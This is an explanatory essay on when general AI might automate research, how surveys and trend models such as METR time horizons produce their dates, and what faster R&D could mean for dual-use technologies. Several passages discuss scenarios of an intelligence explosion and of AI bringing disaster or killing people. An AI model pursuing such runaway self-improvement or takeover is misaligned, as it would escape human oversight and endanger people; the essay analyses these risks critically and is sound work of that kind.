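# When general AI could transform research and development, and what that would mean for dual-use technologies

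## What is being forecast, and what is a dual-use technology?

Forecasts of advanced AI are estimates of when computer systems will be able to do work that now needs skilled people. The kind of work that matters most for dangerous technology is research and development (R&D), which means finding ideas, testing them and turning the good ones into things that work. An AI system that does research could change when other technologies arrive, including some that could kill a great many people.

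The argument that automated research leads to such dangers has five steps. First, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. Second, AI improves faster as a result. Third, the better AI speeds up research in other fields, including biology. Fourth, dangerous technologies therefore arrive sooner. Fifth, protection may arrive later than the dangers do, because a vaccine needs factories and clinics while a virus spreads by itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat the whole chain as a real possibility. The group includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as university researchers. They define an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration in which years of AI progress happen in months or less.

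Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently, but they acknowledge that even AI that outperforms people in every area might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. They also acknowledge that AI could speed up work on safety. So expecting AI to automate AI research in 2027 doesn't imply any particular date for a new weapon.

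### What "AGI" names

Most public discussion reduces all of this to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The term roughly means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. But people set the threshold so differently that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "AGI" only as a vague label for a bundle of milestones and defines each milestone separately.

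In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. A sample of 103 is a poor guide to opinion in the field, but the disagreement over whether AGI already exists shows a problem with the definition. The researchers could all look at the same AI systems, but each had to decide what counts as "a wide range" of tasks.

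Some milestones are more precise. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and asks them about high-level machine intelligence. The AI Futures Project uses three milestones, and gives plainer versions of them in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. OpenAI's target is what it calls an "automated AI researcher", which its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026).

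| Milestone | Who uses it | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human research team in the world without AI |
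| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| "Automated AI researcher" | OpenAI | AI does the work of an AI researcher; the name alone does not settle how much of the work, or how well |

The AI Futures Project defines its terms with numerical thresholds. An automated coder, placed in a present-day AI company, would by itself do as much coding as the company's human coders would without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A superhuman AI researcher must pass that test and also match the company's best researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, using a further 1% of the computing power. Given three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company, top-expert-dominating AI must be able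 to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

The automated-coder test compares AI working alone with people working without AI. It defines a level of ability, but it is weak evidence about jobs. A company could have an automated coder and still employ every one of its engineers, because the two together might do better than either alone.

The milestones also differ in how much physical work they include, so people with the same expectations can give different dates. Suppose two people both expect AI to outdo every expert at computer-based work in 2032, and both expect that robots won't fit pipes and nurse patients more cheaply than people do until 2060. If one forecasts top-expert-dominating AI and the other forecasts high-level machine intelligence, the first will say 2032 and the second 2060.

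Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest AI Impacts survey, gives 2042 as the year by which researchers see an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. For machines able to do every occupation, the even-chance year in the same survey was 2098. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job, and on a plain reading the second date should not be later than the first. AI Impacts is unsure what causes the 56-year gap and suggests that definitions and question wording play a part. Much of the gap probably reflects how people respond to a question rather than what they believe about machines, which is a reason to distrust the precision of both dates.

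Forecasts that use the same term can define it differently. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the term human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but defines it as AI that beats people at every *cognitive* task. It reports a median of 2030 among the participants in its forecasting survey, twelve years earlier than 2042. Some of the difference comes from limiting the definition to cognitive tasks, and some from surveying people who enter forecasting exercises rather than people who publish at AI conferences.

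### Why research became the test

The best-known early version of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues cite his essay and a 1951 piece by Alan Turing as forerunners of their own argument.

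Good's loop requires less than he assumed. A machine that designed AI better than people do could start it even if the machine were bad at law and poetry. Chan and colleagues build on this weaker assumption and focus on AI that does AI R&D, whatever else it can do. Whether the loop would then keep accelerating depends on whether AI systems get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find.

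In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky considered the automation of all research, not just AI research. He wanted to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. He focused on AI that could take over essentially everything people now do "to speed up scientific and technological advancement", and called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA could be a single system or a collection, with one program writing papers, another designing manufacturing processes and others judging the results. None of these systems would have to resemble a human mind, and Karnofsky wrote that this century could be the most important in history even without AGI.

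Karnofsky argued that innovation depends on the number of human minds, which grows slowly. Computers already help, but people still have to do some of the steps, and this limits the pace. If AI could do every step, its owners could copy it, run the copies at different speeds and put some of them to work on making further copies cheaper. The added minds would produce more ideas, some of which would lead to still more minds. Karnofsky thought this could cause explosive scientific progress, which might lead to devastating bioweapons and robot armies, among other things.

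The definition includes no minimum speed-up. A process that automated every human step in research would satisfy it whether the pace rose by a tenth or a hundredfold, but only the hundredfold increase would give explosive science. The claim that full automation must bring an enormous speed-up needs separate evidence.

The difference between AI research and research in general also matters for these forecasts. In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues divide AI R&D into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an AI experiment largely means writing code and assembling data, and running one can be as simple as starting a program. Automation can range from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do all the work. In the intelligence-explosion paper, Chan and colleagues expect that AI R&D may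 be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, many of its results are easy to score, and AI companies know their own working methods better than anyone else's.

Few of those advantages carry over to a drug trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, but they expect large gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or costly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the uncertainty as a balance between how much AI contributes to a field and how much more effort the field needs to keep progressing at its old rate. The AI Futures Project's model does not resolve this uncertainty, because it simulates the automation of AI R&D in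 detail but then converts the result into general ability by a step the project calls very rough.

AI researchers drew the same distinction a decade ago. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports their estimates of the chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Most researchers therefore expected a dramatic increase but thought it might take many years.

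### Dual-use and speculative technologies

A dual-use technology is knowledge, a method or a product that can be used for both benefit and serious harm. One example is software that looks for security flaws in other software. A hospital can use it to find and repair flaws in its patient-record system, but a blackmailer can use the same program to find a flaw and break in. Chan and colleagues also use AI that finds such flaws as an example. For them, the practical question is whether defenders get to use it before the harmful uses spread. A government ban on the tool would also take it away from the hospital.

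Without the word "seriously", the category would include almost everything, since nearly any object can hurt somebody. Forecasters worry about technologies that a small group could use to do damage on a very large scale.

A speculative technology is one that appears physically possible but that nobody has yet built a working version of. Nuclear weapons are dangerous and tightly guarded, but they are not speculative, because they exist. Machines that assemble products atom by atom at industrial scale are speculative, and they also appear to be dual-use. Chan and colleagues list such manufacturing among the benefits that faster AI progress could bring sooner, while MacAskill and Moorhouse list nanotechnology among the destructive technologies it could bring sooner.

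When scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, an atomic bomb was physically possible, but nobody had built one. The first test came about six and a half years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would have happened if the past century's progress had run ten times faster. They estimate that the test would have followed the discovery by around 200 days, leaving governments only that long to understand what was coming.

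The word "appears" in the definition matters because some speculative technologies will turn out to be impossible, or possible but useless. *From AGI to ASI* cautions that even AI far beyond human ability might not produce nanobots that reshape matter at will, or copies of human brains running on computers. A forecast date for a speculative weapon also has much weaker support than one for an automated coder, because a technology nobody has made has no performance record to extrapolate.

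### How to read a forecast

The single year quoted in headlines is usually a median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as it is to happen later or never. A careful forecaster also gives an interval. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a personal timeline for the automation of coding: a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Quoting only "2032" leaves out the nearly six decades between his 10% and 90% dates.

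A group's median leaves out more information than an individual's. The AI Futures Project combines its survey answers by taking each participant's median and then the median of those. This gives the middle participant's estimate, but not how unsure that person is or how far apart the other participants' estimates are.

Survey forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents can be asked for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. The two kinds of answer should be consistent, but they differed widely in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most experts have not thought much about such forecasts.

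Some forecasts depend on stated conditions. The AI Impacts dates assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption (AI Impacts, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which puts the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a condition can change the probability a good deal. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, sees a 25% chance of a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown would certainly push the milestone past that date, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, which is less than even.

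Readers often leave out the condition when they repeat a forecast. The condition matters here because Lifland and colleagues call in the same post for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their forecast assumes that nobody takes this advice.

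## When do experts and forecasters expect it?

In forecasts published in 2026, the year by which some form of general AI has a 50% chance of arriving ranges from 2028 to 2098. Most of the figures come from a survey of AI researchers, a panel of experts and a public forecasting website.

AI Impacts runs the survey. For the latest round, according to Portfolio, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About one in ten replied. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The previous round, in October 2023, had 2,778 participants.

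The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the panel. It gives computer scientists, economists and technologists monthly surveys about the future of AI and compares their answers with the general public's, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Gizmodo reports that the institute looked for people whom policymakers and business leaders would be likely to consult. The institute also surveys "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of predicting all kinds of events. Its newest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The website is Metaculus, where anyone can post and revise forecasts.

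| Forecast | Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Even-chance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, latest round | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Expert panel, April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (assuming this happens before 2100) | 2050 |
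| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes a set of computer-based tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, which include assembling a model car | October 2032 |

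AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work. Its milestone should be easier to reach, yet its experts expect it eight years later than the AI researchers expect theirs. Definitions therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, and some of it must come from who answered and how each group asked the question.

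The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which makes them earlier than the experts' overall forecast. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%. Their overall even-chance date is the later year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). This calculation is rough because it combines medians that may belong to different people.

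Another complication is that panellists predict what the panel will think. In 2025 the institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. Gizmodo reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, and the institute later corrected its own report, which had made the same mistake. The two claims differ because someone could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect a quarter of the panel to say that it did.

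AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so its results show how opinion has changed. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18, though only eight years had passed. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between them.

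Researchers in a newer but much smaller sample expected AGI sooner still. Playtech reports that 19.4% of the 103 researchers in Cybernews's October 2026 poll expected AGI in three to five years. Adding those who said it already exists or will within two years brings the total to 66%. But 52.4% of the sample said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups add up to more than the whole sample, so at least 19 of the 103 researchers must be in both. They may expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened, or they may have answered each question without thinking about the other.

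### Tasks, occupations and the job of AI researcher

The 2098 date is the AI Impacts median forecast for when machines could carry out every occupation, 56 years later than its median for every task. AI Impacts defines both milestones by what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most of the survey's questions go to a random share of respondents, between 5% and 50%. Nobody had to give dates for both tasks and occupations and notice that they clashed. Because questions were assigned at random, the gap can't come from optimists answering about tasks while pessimists answered about occupations.

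The remaining possible explanation is how the questions were asked. The question about tasks asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the question about occupations does not. The occupation question also asks about particular jobs before asking about all of them, and someone who has just thought about surgeons may find it harder to imagine every human worker becoming unnecessary. The word "occupation" may also make people think about whether patients would accept a machine, even though the definition excludes that.

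The gap between the task and occupation dates appears in more than one survey round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting AGI, puts it at more than 69 years in 2023. The occupation date is also unstable. AI Impacts found that expected dates fell by between one and five decades from 2022 to 2023. The task date fell by 12 years, so the larger drop must be in the occupation date. AI Impacts had widened its survey pool from two publication venues to six by then, which may explain some of the change. Even so, a shift of almost half a century in fourteen months suggests that the earlier estimate had little basis.

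The single year that AI Impacts reports also depends on how it combines the answers. Tom Adamczewski describes the procedure in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then chooses how to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and how to merge everyone's curves. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%. Adamczewski also combined the task and occupation answers from 2023. That makes sense if both questions measure the same belief and the answers differ only because of the wording, but if respondents meant different things, the combined date doesn't represent anyone's view.

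The date when machines can do research matters more for technology as a whole than the date when they can do everything. AI Impacts asks how many years it will take until machines can do the job of "AI researcher", and in 2023 people skipped this question more often than any other. AI Impacts says that 10% of those who saw it gave no answer, compared with 4% for the average question. Researchers may find it harder to forecast when their own job will be automated than when other people's jobs will be.

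*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding, then at mathematics and eventually at developing AI, and would turn from an assistant into an independent developer. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A year later, in the Cybernews poll, Playtech found that 26.2% of respondents thought self-improving AI already existed, while 35% thought it was three to 25 years away.

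AI Impacts' 2023 survey also presented respondents with the argument that AI doing research would create a feedback loop, and asked how likely the argument was to be right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that more than half of the large sample saw at least an even chance of technological progress becoming over ten times faster within five years. But presenting an argument before asking about it invites agreement, and respondents didn't have to say which experiments or factories would run ten times faster.

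Forecasters gave much lower odds on a smaller acceleration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up in AI alone. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, which must be the superforecasters' figure because the specialists started at 20%. These answers are compatible with the AI Impacts result because they concern the next few years, while the AI Impacts respondents were imagining a world in which AI already does the research.

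### Who expects it soon, and why

OpenAI has given the most definite date of any AI company. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it set a target of March 2028 for its automated AI researcher. It also said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". Both companies base their claims on what they see inside their own laboratories, and outsiders can check very little of it.

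Some senior academics also think that time is short, though they are less exact. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who once expected such AI in decades or centuries and now thinks it could take only a few years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another founder of the field, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the number. This is an estimate of risk rather than of the chance of AGI, so Hinton could think that very capable AI is likely within ten years and usually survivable, or that it is less likely but more deadly.

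Several forecasters changed their dates in November 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 "after all". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government.

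These views are unusual even among people who work professionally on AI risk, most of whom still expect such dangers to be a few years away, according to Mother Jones. The community is also small, and Cotra and Christiano are married to each other, so the three quotations are not fully independent evidence.

The report surprised people who follow AI closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, since he had already expected something similar. Two weeks after the report, John Croxton (2026) wrote in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

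Most outsiders who changed their forecast dates had to trust Anthropic's conclusion without seeing much of the data, because the company redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that the details would show others how to go faster, which may well be right.

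### Who expects it later, and why

Some sceptics think today's kind of AI won't lead to general AI. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, the date depends on an invention nobody has made yet, and we can't predict it from how fast current models improve. The 52.4% in the Cybernews poll who think a fundamental breakthrough is needed partly agree with him, even if many of them expect it within a few years.

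Others accept that current methods work but expect progress from them to slow. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his writing about AI and computing power, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Kokotajlo predicts the opposite for the same year, so the next twelve months should largely settle which of them was closer.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts the reasoning behind early dates in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote it about a year before METR's report, just after Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast later. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027 and disaster following soon after. Marcus accepts that this could happen but thinks it far more likely that it won't, and he finds thin logic behind the scenario's most dramatic claims. He expected no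 AGI this decade. He argued partly that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him, but he can no longer use that argument after November 2026.

According to Twyman's personal newsletter, *Daily AI Report from D.C*, the AI researcher and programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, then wrote in December, after trying new coding agents, that his profession was being "dramatically refactored". He didn't give a new date for AGI. The two statements are compatible, because programming has unusually clear tests of success, so AI could transform it years before AGI arrives.

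*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, also centres on this point. Naam compares well-known forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the systems handle much shorter pieces of real research than forecast, and that the gap is growing. From June to October, the length of task that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. He argues that this is because test designers choose tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is full of unclear goals and half-finished decisions.

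Naam's evidence and METR's concern different things, although they seem to conflict. Naam looks at the length of tasks that OpenAI's and Google's models can finish, using little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published the equivalent. METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models improve, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. Both findings would be correct if AI greatly sped up model improvement by doing thousands of short tasks for human researchers, which is possible. They would still point to different dates for a system that replaces the researchers, because such a system must also do long and messy tasks.

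### Do early dates serve to raise money?

Companies that promise AGI within two years have an obvious interest in being believed. Marcus describes scenarios such as *AI 2027* as "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay more for a company that seems about to build AGI. He argues that when outside groups write such scenarios, they draw attention away from the flaws in the companies' own stories and give more power to the companies racing hardest towards AGI.

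Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, develops the criticism into a theory, based on statements and documents from people who lead AGI development. Ordinary product hype fades quickly because customers soon find out whether the product works. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the distant future, so nobody can show today that the promise is false, and investment and attention keep coming. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that if people believe AGI is inevitable and urgent, they will see regulation as an obstacle and private companies as the natural choice to decide the future.

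One reply is that some people give up money to say the same thing. Jacob Coxon, who worked for three years on training AI at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. International Business Times reports that he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He also said that executives sound calmer in public than in private, which, if true, means the marketing hides their fear. His testimony is good evidence that the belief is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong about dates, and people who work together for years at one company can come to share the same mistake.

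The criticism also applies more strongly to a promise of AGI "in the coming decades", which nobody can check, than to OpenAI's forecast of March 2028 or Kokotajlo's of 2027, which can soon be checked. But OpenAI will decide for itself whether what it has in March 2028 counts as an automated AI researcher, so it has some leeway in judging its own forecast.

Company staff may give earlier dates than academics because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies betting on them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested this to Fortune (2025), and it is a simpler explanation than commercial interest. If he is right, asking a hundred employees is less informative than it sounds, because the companies have in effect already selected them for their answer.

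### How far to trust expert opinion

The AI Impacts survey has the reverse problem. Its organisers think it includes too few people from the leading companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. AI Impacts also found a smaller distortion in 2023. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Correcting for either imbalance would probably make the median date earlier. The review of AGI forecasting raises the opposite concern, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts tries to limit this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. Its 10% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, but the opinions of the other 90% are unknown.

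The age of the answers is a bigger problem. The people who gave the 2042 date did so in December 2024, 21 months before it was published, so they had not seen any models from 2025 or 2026, including the coding agents that changed Karpathy's tone. The Metaculus dates from July 2026 and the institute's dates from April and May are much more recent, but they also predate METR's report.

AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It defends the survey by arguing that governments deciding whether to regulate a technology already rely on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of one official. This defence is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer 2042 to 2035 or 2055.

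Some past forecasts can now be checked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked predictions from the 2016 survey about achievements such as winning the World Series of Poker. Researchers had expected six of them too early and six too late, and most of the errors were small. That is a good result for people who are not trained forecasters. But these were narrow tasks a few years away, and skill at predicting them may not carry over to predicting when AI will replace a research team.

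Forecasters have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, which is closer to research. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. The website is part of a campaign against building superhuman AI, so its examples are naturally chosen to suit that case, but this one is fair.

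Another forecast may prove even less accurate. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, according to VentureBeat, researchers expected AI to need 27 years, or until 2050, to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *AI #196*, thezvi reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians outside the company still need to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. If they do, the researchers' estimate was 24 years too late.

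The Forecasting Research Institute similarly concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. But AI improves fastest on benchmarks, and Naam objects that this improvement outpaces useful work. Experts could therefore be too pessimistic about test scores but about right on when AI will be able to run a research programme.

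Forecasters who react quickly to news have a different weakness, which is that their dates can move by years within a single year. At the turn of 2026 many of them were moving their dates later. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said people were doing so as they realised how "jagged" AI's performance was, meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others. The podcaster Rob Wiblin concluded early in the year that AI was in a slump, and Twyman reports that he took it back about two months later. By November Kokotajlo had moved his date from 2027 to a later one and back to 2027. Each change followed real evidence, but forecasts that have moved this much can easily do so again.

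## How are the dates calculated?

Forecasters such as Kokotajlo can revise a date by years within months because they calculate it from data that change. They usually choose a quantity that has grown steadily, decide what value it must reach before AI can do the job in question, and extend the trend to that value. Forecasters disagree about which quantity to use, how fast it is growing and what value is high enough.

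### From brains to tests

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much calculation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when a developer could afford it. Nobody knew the amount, so she based her estimates on biology. A human brain may perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or some 30 years, to grow up and learn a profession. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ calculations for a lifetime of learning. As an upper extreme, Cotra put the work of every animal brain in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ calculations. She gave most weight to figures in between, which came from assumptions about training an artificial network as capable as a brain.

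She then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount of computation reaches the required amount. Weighing her anchors together gave a median of about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

The anchors span 17 powers of ten. If the amount of computation developers could afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every three years, going from the lowest anchor to the highest would take 51 years, so the estimated date depends mostly on the choice of anchor. Developers had passed 10²⁴ calculations by 2023 without producing anything that could replace a researcher. This is evidence against the lowest anchor, at least with the methods of the time, but it doesn't rule out the others.

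In 2020 forecasters had little to use except guesses about what AI would need. Once language models began to write working programs, forecasters could measure what AI did. But ordinary tests are poor at showing long-term trends. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, and nobody can compare those scores with scores on the harder test that replaces it. To solve this, METR in 2025 put tasks from different tests on one scale, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its first collection ranged from 66 small pieces of software work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts make progress when given eight hours.

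### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and records how often the model succeeds. Models usually do well on tasks that take people a minute and badly on tasks that take people a week, and METR fits a curve to the decline. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, this is a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

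P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR repeats this for each model and plots the horizons against release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

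*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

The hours in a horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in a few minutes. The horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, the same model's horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes.

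### Turning the trend into a date

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings. The date when AI reaches a horizon of a working month depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for 3.4 doublings | Date, counting from March 2026 |
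|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January table, models since 2024 | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Later readings | 13.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 196 days | METR's January table, models since 2019 | 22 months | January 2028 |

The three dates differ by a year because forecasters can start the trend line in different years. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. On three of four measures, including METR's horizon, progress had sped up, and two separate straight lines fit best. The break between them appears to be due to reasoning models such as o1. This supports using the recent, faster line more than it supports a curve that keeps getting steeper, which some early forecasts need.

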